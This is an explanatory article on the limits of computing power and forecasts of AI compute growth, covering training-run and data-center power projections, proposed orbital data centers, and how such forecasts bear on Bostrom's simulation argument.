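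An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, below which nothing can stay without constant cooling. Dividing the total energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, the most the civilisation could ever process. If it computed where it found the energy and sent home only the results, it could process about a sixth as much.

Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years. A quantity that doubles every 18 months doubles 400 times in 600 years, growing by a factor of 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, so they seem to have started from about one bit. The world's AI chips can now perform about 10³⁰ operations a year. Growth from there at the same rate would reach the same limit in roughly 450 years.

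The speed of light would slow exponential growth in computing long before the universe's resources ran out. Under Bostrom's limit, the territory of a civilisation expanding at that speed grows with the cube of time, so it would increase eightfold, or three doublings, between the thousandth and two-thousandth years of expansion. Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, would require 667 doublings in the same period. Even the eightfold figure overstates the gain in usable material, because matter is thinly scattered between the stars.

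The limit for computing on Earth is even closer. Laughlin and Adams estimate that computing uses about a five-millionth as much energy as the planet receives in sunlight. They calculate that if demand keeps growing exponentially, it will exceed all of that sunlight, the amount of which is fixed, in about a century. This is extrapolated from a trend and could be wrong by decades.

### Firm limits and engineering guesses

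The firmest limits in these calculations are the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and the maximum computing speed for a given energy, because they follow from basic physics and apply to any design. The Sun's power output is known from measurement. Krauss and Starkman's bound is less secure because it also assumes that the universe will go on accelerating at a steady rate, and they note that a faster acceleration would make the bound much tighter.

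These limits only determine what is impossible. The estimates of what someone could build, including the 10⁴² operations per second, depend on engineering guesses about how efficient the processors are, how thin the collectors can be, how wide the links are, and how nearly reversible the logic is. The weakest part of the 10⁴² estimate is Drexler's untested calculation of how much heat his processors would give off. If they gave off ten times as much, the Sun could power only a tenth as many operations.

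The construction schedules rest on assumed growth rates. Dyson's 3,000 years is roughly how long industry would take to grow a trillionfold at 1% a year. Going from the energy use he assumed for 1960 to the Sun's full output requires about 45 doublings. That would take some 3,000 years at his rate, but only 45 years if self-copying machines doubled in number every year. Bradbury's date of 2250 similarly extends trends in silicon production on Earth. Nobody has built machines that copy themselves in space, so there is no measured rate to use instead.

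The schedules also assume that somebody will want that much computing. Dyson based this assumption on population pressure, and Sandberg based it on competition for resources. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that a nineteenth-century economist could have extrapolated the demand for horseshoes in the same way and recommended training many more blacksmiths.

Astronomers can look for evidence of Dyson's expectation that any industrial species would surround its star within a few thousand years. The notes published with his paper mention a search of infrared satellite data at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, that found 17 ambiguous candidates. The searchers rated only four of them as highly as "amusing but still questionable". The lack of a clear detection is weak evidence against Dyson's expectation, because there may be few other industrial species to find.

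## Forecasts of computing for AI, on Earth and in orbit

Forecasts of computing power for AI look years ahead rather than centuries, so several made since 2020 can already be checked. Most predict either the size of the largest training run, meaning the total arithmetic used to create one AI model, or the electricity that AI data centers will need.

### Why training runs grow faster than chips improve

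The computing used in a training run equals the speed of each chip times the number of chips times how long they run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor for the largest models since 2018. The last column gives each factor's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 41% | 27% |
| Number of chips | 69% | 41% |
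| Length of the run | 53% | 33% |

Multiplying these rates together gives training runs that grow about 3.6 times larger each year. A direct estimate gives 4.2 times. The two differ because the records for many models lack one or more of the numbers. Epoch AI left out a possible fourth factor, how fully each run uses its chips. This seemed to improve by about 10% a year, but figures were available for only 22 models.

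Only the first factor is an improvement in the hardware. The other two mean buying or renting more chips and using them for longer, and the faster chips also cost more each. Epoch AI found that a dollar bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, budgets must grow 2.8 times a year for the computing used in training runs to grow 4.2 times a year. By this estimate, spending accounts for over 70% of the growth.

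Individual companies' budgets show the same trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

For the industry as a whole, the split is more even. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. With performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, that implies that spending on chips grew by about 68% a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expected similar growth in investment. Capital investment by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise a further 75% in 2026, according to *Data centre electricity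 use surged in 2025*.

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast how much computing power a fixed budget of $1,000 would buy. At these rates, the same $1,000 would buy about seven times as much computing power after five years, while the largest training run would become 1,300 times larger. If companies stopped raising their budgets, training runs would soon grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper.

### Cotra's projection

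In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. "TAI" is transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system, partly from Carlsmith's work on the brain, and then asked when somebody could afford it. The second step needed a forecast of the largest affordable training run, which she built from two assumptions:

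- A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and this would double every two and a half years.
- The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

For 2025 this gives 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar times a billion dollars, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was a bold forecast in 2020, when training GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and probably cost a few million dollars. It was close to Epoch AI's July 2026 estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest known training run. AI companies now rarely publish these numbers, so there may have been larger runs.

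Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 look too slow. They have the largest training run growing by only 87% a year, and chips have lately improved faster per dollar than she assumed. She also expected spending on a single training run to take decades to reach her limit. But by the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks was already 1.4% of US output, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That total pays for thousands of training runs and for serving over a billion users, so it hasn't broken her limit, but it shows how quickly spending has grown. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

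### Epoch AI's four limits

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* instead started from the trend of training runs growing fourfold a year and looked for physical limits that would stop this growth. The table shows the largest training run each limit would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
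| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Networks like those of 2024 | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A model divides its data into tokens, which are often fragments of words. The web has about 500 trillion words of distinct text, and the study estimated that images, video and sound might triple the usable total.

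The latency limit is less familiar. A model trains on one batch of data at a time, adjusting its connections after each. Every batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, which takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Developers can use fewer, larger batches, but beyond a certain size, adding more data to each batch improves the model less and less. A large enough training run therefore has too many batches to finish in a reasonable time.

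The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run, which was itself about 10,000 times the size of GPT-2's. Electric power would be the first constraint, followed by the supply of chips.

The study's power estimate started from Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 model. Training it took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But in the study's forecast, chips would become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and training runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

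To see whether one company could get that much, the study assumed that US data-center capacity would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90. Websites, cloud storage and other ordinary uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one run, that run would have 8 gigawatts.

The estimate of 30 gigawatts for AI now looks low. In its main annual report, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA expects the world to add 120 gigawatts of data-center capacity by the end of the decade. More than three quarters of this would be for AI, according to *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. If the United States got half of that AI capacity, it would add about 45 gigawatts to what AI data centers there already use.

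Individual sites are on or ahead of schedule. The largest reached about 1.1 gigawatts by mid-2026, and the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a single site would pass 6 gigawatts in the second half of 2028. Computing power per site has grown even faster, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI lists a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, as the record holder in August 2024, with computing power equivalent to 80,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 has nearly twenty times as much.

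The supply of chips also seems adequate. By Epoch AI's count, the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026. If that number only doubled each year, there would be about 540 million by the end of 2030. The study's assumption is that one company could gather 10% to 40% of the supply. A 20% share would be over 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the study's estimate.

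Power and chips are only the requirements for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and forecasts of the runs themselves are harder to check. Epoch AI's forecast of fourfold growth a year, starting from Llama 3.1, puts the largest run at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2026. Cotra's assumptions give about 7 × 10²⁶, so the largest known run, at 5 × 10²⁶, fits both forecasts about equally well. The forecasts then diverge quickly, and by 2030 Cotra's is about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than a twentieth of Epoch AI's.

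### RAND's 68 gigawatts

*AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), from the American policy research institute RAND, extrapolates two trends. The growth in the supply of AI chips implies that the world's AI data centers could need 10 gigawatts of additional capacity in 2025 and 68 gigawatts in total by 2027. The growth in training runs implies that a single site could need 1 gigawatt by 2028 and 8 gigawatts by 2030. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives two more figures for RAND's projection, about 21 gigawatts in 2025 and up to 327 in 2030.

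Reports often confuse AI data centers with data centers in general, which also run websites, email and company databases. The table lists RAND's figures for AI beside the IEA's, as reported by Portfolio and Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

| What the figure covers | Date | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite | September 2026 | 17 |
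| The same sites when complete | Not given | About 50 |
| All data centers, IEA | 2026 | 120 |
| All data centers, IEA scenario | 2030 | 240 |
| All AI data centers, RAND | 2027 | 68 |
| All AI data centers, RAND | 2030 | Up to 327 |

None of these rows gives AI's total power demand for 2026, which is needed to check RAND's forecast, but the number of installed chips gives a rough range. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that those chips needed over 10 gigawatts. At the same ratio, the 20.2 million H100 equivalents of March 2026 would need over 13 gigawatts. If each needed 1,700 watts, like an H100 with its share of the cooling and other equipment, the total would be 34 gigawatts. That is probably too high, because newer chips use less power for the same work.

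RAND's forecast path reaches about 24 gigawatts in March 2026, near the middle of this range. So the forecast has been roughly right so far, though the range is too wide to judge it more precisely.

Whether AI reaches 68 gigawatts by the end of 2027 depends on how fast new sites open. If AI has 30 gigawatts now and the 90 gigawatts in the IEA's scenario are added at an even pace by the end of 2030, it would have about 54 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and reach 68 in the second half of 2028. On these assumptions, RAND's forecast would be less than a year too early, a small error for an extrapolation of capacity that was nearly doubling every year.

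The two forecasts are much further apart for 2030. RAND's upper figure of 327 gigawatts for AI alone is more than the IEA expects for all data centers. RAND calculated what would happen if exponential growth continued, to warn that American companies might move abroad for lack of power. The IEA's scenario allows for equipment shortages and slow grid connections, which makes its lower figure more believable.

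Single sites have grown faster than RAND forecast. One passed 1 gigawatt in 2026, two years early, and at the current pace one would reach 8 gigawatts around the end of 2028. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* made a similar extrapolation, in which the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The largest sites are ahead of that forecast too.

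Data centers also use much less power on average than their capacity. The IEA expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts. That is less than half of their capacity in that year, because data centers rarely run everything at full power and their owners build in reserves. Comparing RAND's 68 gigawatts of capacity with average consumption would therefore make RAND's figure wrongly seem far too high.

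### Data centers in orbit

Some companies propose putting AI chips on satellites to avoid the shortage of power on the ground. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time. Google calculates that a panel there can produce up to eight times as much energy as the same panel on Earth.

Google announced the research programme Project Suncatcher in November 2025 with a technical paper, *Towards a Future Space-Based, Highly Scalable AI Infrastructure System Design*. The paper describes a cluster of 81 satellites at an altitude of about 650 kilometres, flying within a kilometre of the cluster's centre and exchanging data by laser. They must fly this close because training needs very fast links between chips, and a laser beam spreads out with distance. In a laboratory test, one pair of transceivers carried 800 gigabits per second in each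 direction. Google planned to launch two prototype satellites with the satellite company Planet by early 2027.

The paper doesn't give the cluster's total power, but it uses a figure of 28 kilowatts for one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. If each of the cluster's 81 satellites produced that much, the cluster would produce about 2.3 megawatts. Matching Colossus 2 would take nearly 500 such clusters.

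SpaceX's plan is far larger. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centers, at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. The application describes launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, each tonne carrying 100 kilowatts of computing, which would add 100 gigawatts a year. Each year's addition would nearly equal the total that the IEA expects the whole world to add on the ground by 2030. If each flight of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, carried 200 tonnes, the plan would require 5,000 flights a year, or about 14 a day.

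The application calls this a first step toward a civilisation that uses the Sun's full power, which would require a Dyson swarm. If 100 gigawatts were added each year, reaching that power would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ years.

#### Launch costs

Google's case for computing in orbit depends on the price of launching a kilogram. At $3,600, the launch alone costs about $15,000 for each kilowatt of power per year of the satellite's life. At $200, it costs about $800, within the $570 to $3,000 that data centers on Earth pay for electricity. Google thinks the price could fall to $200 by the mid-2030s if SpaceX's prices keep falling by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. It calculates that this would take about 180 Starship flights a year.

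Elon Musk expects it much sooner. When SpaceX took over his AI company xAI in February 2026, he estimated that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI computing within two to three years, or by early 2029 at the latest. The two dates differ mostly because the companies disagree about how soon Starship launches will become cheap and frequent, which neither can calculate.

Even with cheap launches, most of the cost of computing in orbit would remain. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run's chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. On that estimate, even free power would cut the combined cost by less than 30%, and that saving would have to cover both the satellites and their launch.

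#### Cooling and weight

Many engineers object first to the cooling. Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A perfectly black surface at a temperature of T kelvin radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 20°C, or 293 kelvin, a flat panel of one square metre radiates 418 watts from each side, or 836 in total.

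Starcloud, an American company that also wants to build data centers in orbit, answers the objection in its 2024 paper *Why We Should Train AI in Space*. It calculates that a radiator sheds about three times as much heat per square metre as a solar panel generates in electricity, so the radiators could be smaller than the panels. For one gigawatt, ideal radiators would cover about 1.2 square kilometres and the panels about 3.5. Real radiators would be somewhat larger, because they also absorb heat from the Earth and are not perfectly black.

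That is a good answer to the claim that cooling is impossible, but both structures would be much larger than anything now in orbit. A former NASA engineer argued in the 2025 essay *Datacenters in Space Are a Terrible, Horrible, No Good Idea* that even the International Space Station's solar arrays, which total about 2,500 square metres, could power only roughly 200 AI chips.

Weight may be the harder problem. SpaceX's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne allows ten kilograms per kilowatt for the panels, radiators, chips, lasers and frame. One of Nvidia's large server racks, the GB200 NVL72, weighs about 1,360 kilograms and draws about 120 kilowatts. That is about 11 kilograms per kilowatt, which exceeds the allowance even without panels or radiators. A satellite could leave out much of the rack's metal, but SpaceX would have to redesign almost everything for low weight.

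#### Radiation and repairs

Radiation damages chips and flips bits in memory. Google tested its own AI chips in a proton beam. The memory was the most sensitive part and began to malfunction at nearly three times the dose expected over five years in orbit behind shielding. No chip failed permanently at up to twenty times the expected dose. The results are encouraging for single chips, but they do not show how often a training run on thousands of them would go wrong.

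Chips also fail for ordinary reasons. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1, most of them due to hardware. A technician can replace a failed part on the ground, but in orbit the simplest remedy is to launch spares, which adds weight and cost. Google's announcement lists reliability in orbit among the problems still to solve, along with managing heat and sending enough data to the ground.

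Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip in November 2025. The launch shows that the hardware can work in orbit, but the economic argument for orbital computing assumes gigawatts of capacity and launch prices lower than any customer has yet paid.

### What could slow growth before 2030

On the ground, the most immediate limit is connecting to the grid. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, planned data centers would need far more power than the grid can supply at its present peak. The IEA concludes that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including both power plants and large consumers, are waiting for a connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Developers often apply in several places for one data center, so the queue exaggerates demand, but the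 wait still lasts years in many regions.

Some companies plan to burn gas on site instead. Portfolio reports that by August 2026 they had proposed about 180 gigawatts of gas plants for data centers in the United States, more than the capacity of all the world's data centers. Few of these plants are close to running. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on an earlier IEA report, 70 gigawatts of on-site power had been proposed and only 5.6 were under construction. It gives a wait of five years for a gas turbine and two to three for a transformer, so a company that orders a turbine now will get it after 2030.

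Memory is the next constraint. *Ελλείψεις στα τσιπ μνήμης*, an article on the Greek business site newmoney, reports that Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, expects DRAM manufacturing capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. SK Hynix has already sold its output through 2029. The computing power of new AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year. For that to continue, AI chips would have to use memory that would otherwise go into phones and laptops, as they have in 2026, or do more computing with each gigabyte. The first can't go on for many years, because phones and laptops use a limited amount of memory.

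Money is a less certain limit. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. But after looking at Anthropic's plans in August, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

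The IEA's totals imply that growth in spending will slow sharply. The agency expects about $4 trillion of further investment in data centers by 2030, or roughly $1 trillion a year. The five companies in its count were on course to spend about $700 billion in 2026. If their spending kept rising by 75% a year, it would reach about $6.6 trillion in 2030 alone.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and argues that existing trends can continue to the end of the decade. It lists the most likely causes of a slowdown as shortages of chips or energy, a shift in investor sentiment, and tight regulation. It also argues that AI could accelerate these trends by automating research.

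### After 2030

Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become 53% longer each year, which cannot continue at this rate for long, whatever happens to budgets. After three more years, a run that now takes 100 days would take almost a year. Epoch AI thinks companies are unlikely to train a model for longer than a year, because better methods would appear in the meantime and the model would be out of date. In later work with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI expected the annual increase in run length to slow to between 10% and 20%. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 2.7 times a year instead of 4.2.

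AI companies can also increase their computing for a time by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of AI computing in 2025. Taking all of it would give them a one-time increase of at most five times.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth, which is that bigger machines take longer to build. A cluster of 100,000 chips typically takes one to two years, although xAI finished its first Colossus in 122 days, and Meta's Hyperion site, at over 1.5 gigawatts, was due to take four or five years. Investors like to see what one machine achieves before they pay for the next. If each machine is ten times as large as the last, computing power grows tenfold a year when each takes one year to build, but only about 2.2-fold a year when each takes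 three. There is little sign of this slowdown yet, since the largest sites still go from empty land to operation in under two years.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training runs will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that progress that took about six years would take 20 to 25. Epoch AI's rates imply a similar slowdown. If budgets stopped growing and only the 49% annual gain in computing per dollar remained, each tenfold increase in the size of training runs would take 3.6 times as long as it does now.

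The IEA's longer forecast is consistent with budgets that level off. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the IEA expects investment to total $32 trillion by 2050. Subtracting the first $4 trillion leaves about $1.4 trillion a year for the twenty years to 2050, not much more than the IEA expects for the late 2020s. With budgets that flat, going from a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to one a hundred times larger would take until the early 2040s, compared with 2034 at the pace of the past few years.

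## The simulation argument, which uses the forecasts without their dates

Bostrom's simulation argument, the best-known use of these forecasts, requires vast computing power to exist at some time, but not by any particular date. A slowdown after 2030 would therefore not affect the argument, though it would push back every date predicted by extending a trend.

Bostrom supposes that the forecasts are right. Later generations might then use their computers to run what he calls ancestor-simulations, which are simulations of their own history detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. If they ran a great many, most people with experiences like those of people today would live in simulations.

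The argument also needs two philosophical assumptions. The first is that a mind doesn't require a biological brain, and that a computer that copied a brain's structure in enough detail, perhaps down to each synapse, would be conscious too. The second is that if x% of all people with humanlike experiences live in simulations, someone with no information about which group they are in should put the chance that they are simulated at x%. Bostrom compares this to a gene that x% of people carry and that has no noticeable effect. Anyone who hasn't been tested for it should put their chance of carrying it at x%.

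### The formula and the three alternatives

Bostrom uses four quantities:

- fₚ is the fraction of civilisations at a human level of technology that survive to reach a posthuman stage.
- fᵢ is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that contain interested individuals with enough resources to run many.
- Nᵢ is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
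- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

For each civilisation there are on average H real people and fₚ × fᵢ × Nᵢ × H simulated ones. The simulated fraction is therefore:

fₛᵢₘ = fₚfᵢNᵢH / (fₚfᵢNᵢH + H) = fₚfᵢNᵢ / (fₚfᵢNᵢ + 1)

Suppose 1% of civilisations become posthuman, 1% of those are interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations. Then fₚfᵢNᵢ is 100, and 99% of people live in simulations. The fraction is small only if fₚfᵢNᵢ is well below 1. The forecasts of computing power enter here, because Bostrom uses them to argue that Nᵢ is extremely large. If it is, at least one of three things must be true:

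1. fₚ ≈ 0: almost no civilisation reaches a posthuman stage.
2. fᵢ ≈ 0: almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. fₛᵢₘ ≈ 1: almost everyone with humanlike experiences lives in a simulation, so people today almost certainly do.

The argument gives no reason to choose among its three possibilities. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's belief roughly evenly among them. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gives the third a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number.

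### The cost of simulating human history

Bostrom assumes that the brains would take most of the computing, and estimates the cost of simulating every human life so far by multiplying four numbers:

- 100 billion people, times 50 years each, is 5 × 10¹² years of life.
- At 30 million seconds a year, that is 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds.
- At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, the total is 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations.

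The paper gives a range of 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is fifteen times too low at both ends. In the first version, from 2001, Bostrom counted only 3 million seconds in a year and gave a range of 10³² to 10³⁵. He later corrected the number of seconds and raised the range tenfold, but the old range was already fifteen times lower than his own figures implied.

The mistake hardly matters. Bostrom says a planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations per second could simulate all of human history in one second with less than a millionth of its power. The correct figure is up to fifteen millionths, so the computer could still simulate human history at least 67,000 times every second.

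His figure for the brain is a more serious problem. The low estimate of 10¹⁴ is for matching what a brain can do, but the argument needs a copy detailed enough to be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom put a copy that includes the brain's chemistry at 10²⁵ operations per second. With that figure, simulating all of human history would take 1.5 × 10⁴⁵ operations, or 25 minutes on the planet-sized computer. If that computer were also a thousand times slower than Bradbury thought, it would need about 17 days. On these numbers, Bostrom is right to say that errors of several orders of magnitude don't affect his argument.

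The conclusion depends on machines far more powerful than today's. Colossus 2 would need about 160,000 years to simulate human history once, even at the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power.

### Why the argument needs no date

None of the four quantities contains a date. fₚ includes every civilisation that ever becomes posthuman, however long it takes, and Nᵢ includes every simulation such a civilisation ever runs. The date inside a simulation also need not match the date outside. A computer built 200,000 years from now could simulate the year 2026, and the simulated people would see no such computers around them.

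The argument therefore doesn't require the technology to exist yet. Bostrom accepts that people today could be an early generation, living before any simulations begin. But if simulated people vastly outnumber real ones, and everyone guesses that they belong to an early, real generation, almost everyone guesses wrong.

In *Simulation Inferences*, Gwern shows how little the argument depends on a trend. He first calculates that after 57 years of Moore's law from 2009, an Earth-sized volume of hardware could match Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer. But even if Moore's law stopped within a few doublings, he argues, people could still make durable, low-power processors and accumulate them over thousands of years. He concludes that accepting the first alternative requires a reason why civilisations would never reach the necessary computing power.

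### Power that comes late, never comes, or cannot exist

Making "no assumptions about the time-scale" allows for a long delay, but not for every way the forecasts could fail.

| What happens | What changes in the formula | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The power comes late | Nothing directly, though fₚ falls if civilisations die out while waiting | It still works |
| Physics allows the power, but it never comes | fₚ if civilisations die out, collapse or stagnate; fᵢ if they could run simulations but don't want to | It still works, and the first or second alternative is true |
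| Physics forbids the power | Nᵢ is small or zero | Its premise is false |

A delay can matter indirectly. If a civilisation has a 1% chance of dying out each century, only about one in 23,000 would survive for 100,000 years. Then fₚ would be close to zero in the ordinary sense, and the first alternative would be true. The third could be true as well. If one survivor in a hundred were interested and ran a trillion simulations, there would still be hundreds of thousands of simulated histories for every real one. The planet-sized computer could run a trillion simulations in less than six months if each brain took 10¹⁷ operations per second.

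After a long delay, each simulation also requires more computation, because there is more history to simulate. Ten billion people living for another 100,000 years would add 200 times as many years of life as Bostrom counted. The planet-sized computer would then need about three thousandths of a second for each simulation instead of fifteen millionths.

If physics forbids the computing power that the simulations need, which of the three alternatives is true, if any, depends on what "posthuman" means. In the 2003 paper, a posthuman civilisation has most of the technology that physics can be shown to allow. Such a civilisation could exist and want to run simulations but be unable to, so all three alternatives could be false as the formula states them. But the second alternative would be true as the paper's abstract states it, because the abstract says more broadly that posthuman civilisations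 are extremely unlikely to *run* many simulations. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom and Kulczycki count powerful simulation technology as part of being posthuman, which would make fₚ zero and the first alternative true.

Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, avoids the problem by saying that people today are probably simulated unless posthuman civilisations are unable or unwilling to run simulations. "Unable" covers both civilisations that never exist and technology that cannot work. On any of these wordings, if physics rules out the necessary computing power, the argument does not support the idea that people today live in a simulation.

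### Stagnation without extinction

Bostrom states the first alternative as the claim that humanity is very likely to "go extinct" before it reaches a posthuman stage. The condition fₚ ≈ 0 is broader, because a civilisation that survives for millions of years at about the present level of technology also fails to become posthuman.

He noticed this, and wrote in the 2003 paper that the first alternative is compatible with a long period at or somewhat above present technology, followed by extinction. He added that technological civilisation might collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely. Stagnation followed by extinction fits his wording literally, because the species dies out before becoming posthuman. Primitive societies that last indefinitely are consistent with fₚ ≈ 0, but they don't fit the wording because the species doesn't die out.

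*The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2009) still describes the first alternative as almost all civilisations going extinct before technological maturity. But *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) treats extinction, recurrent collapse and a lasting plateau as separate futures. Goff (2025) summarises a 2013 paper in which Bostrom also lists permanent stagnation as a different class of disaster from extinction. The formula supports only the broader claim that almost no civilisation becomes posthuman. A reader who rejects the other two alternatives should conclude that humanity will probably never have vast computing power, which is much less grim than concluding that it will soon die out.

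### When the populations differ

Long stagnation also exposes a mistake in the formula. H cancels only if civilisations that run simulations have about as many people before they start as civilisations that never run any. Bostrom and Kulczycki pointed out that the two numbers could differ greatly.

For example, suppose there are two civilisations. One stagnates and dies out after 10 trillion people have lived in it. The other becomes posthuman after 100 billion people and runs ten simulations of its history. Here fₚ is one half, so the formula gives 83% as the fraction of people who live in simulations. But there are 1 trillion simulated people and 10.1 trillion real ones, so the true fraction is 9%.

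Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first assumes that the populations don't differ by an astronomical factor, such as more than a million. If civilisations that run simulations typically have 100 billion people before they do so, the others would have to average more than 10¹⁷ people to break the assumption. At 20 billion people at a time, that would take about 100 million years. So the length of time matters, but only if civilisations stagnate for a very long time.

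The other repair is to count only people at a similar point in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki rank people by how close they were born to the invention of the first processor that ran at a million cycles per second. Every history that gets that far has exactly one person with rank one billion, however long it goes on afterwards. Someone with that rank can therefore compare the number of simulated histories with the number of real ones, and ignore how many people each contains.

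They also describe a situation in which dates would matter. Suppose that every civilisation that runs ancestor-simulations starts within a year of inventing that processor, and shuts down any simulation whose inhabitants haven't started their own within a few years of inventing it. People today have had such processors for decades without running ancestor-simulations, which would be evidence that they are not in one. Nobody has a reason to believe that civilisations follow this rule, but the example shows that the argument can ignore dates only while nothing is known about when simulations begin and end.

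*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* finds errors in both repairs and judges the corrected versions much less impressive. It also objects that vague words for size make the originals sound stronger than they are. Numbers make the conclusion easier to judge. Suppose interested civilisations run a trillion simulations each and populations differ by up to a factor of a million. Then fewer than 99% of people live in simulations only if, for every civilisation that runs simulations, at least 10,000 run none. How believable that ratio is depends on how dangerous one thinks the path to a posthuman stage is.

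### Vazza's energy calculation

Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, argues that physics forbids the computing power a simulation would need. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the Bekenstein bound, which limits a region of radius R and energy E to at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. He takes this as the amount of information needed to describe the region completely. He then multiplies the number of bits by the minimum energy per bit, kT ln 2, with T set to 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space.

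| What the computer simulates | Bits | Energy to store them once, in joules |
|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁵² |
| The Earth in low resolution | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

The visible universe contains only about 3 × 10⁷¹ joules, so nobody inside a similar universe could simulate all of it. Storing the Earth in full detail would require converting more than 140,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy, and each step of the simulation would require about as much energy again.

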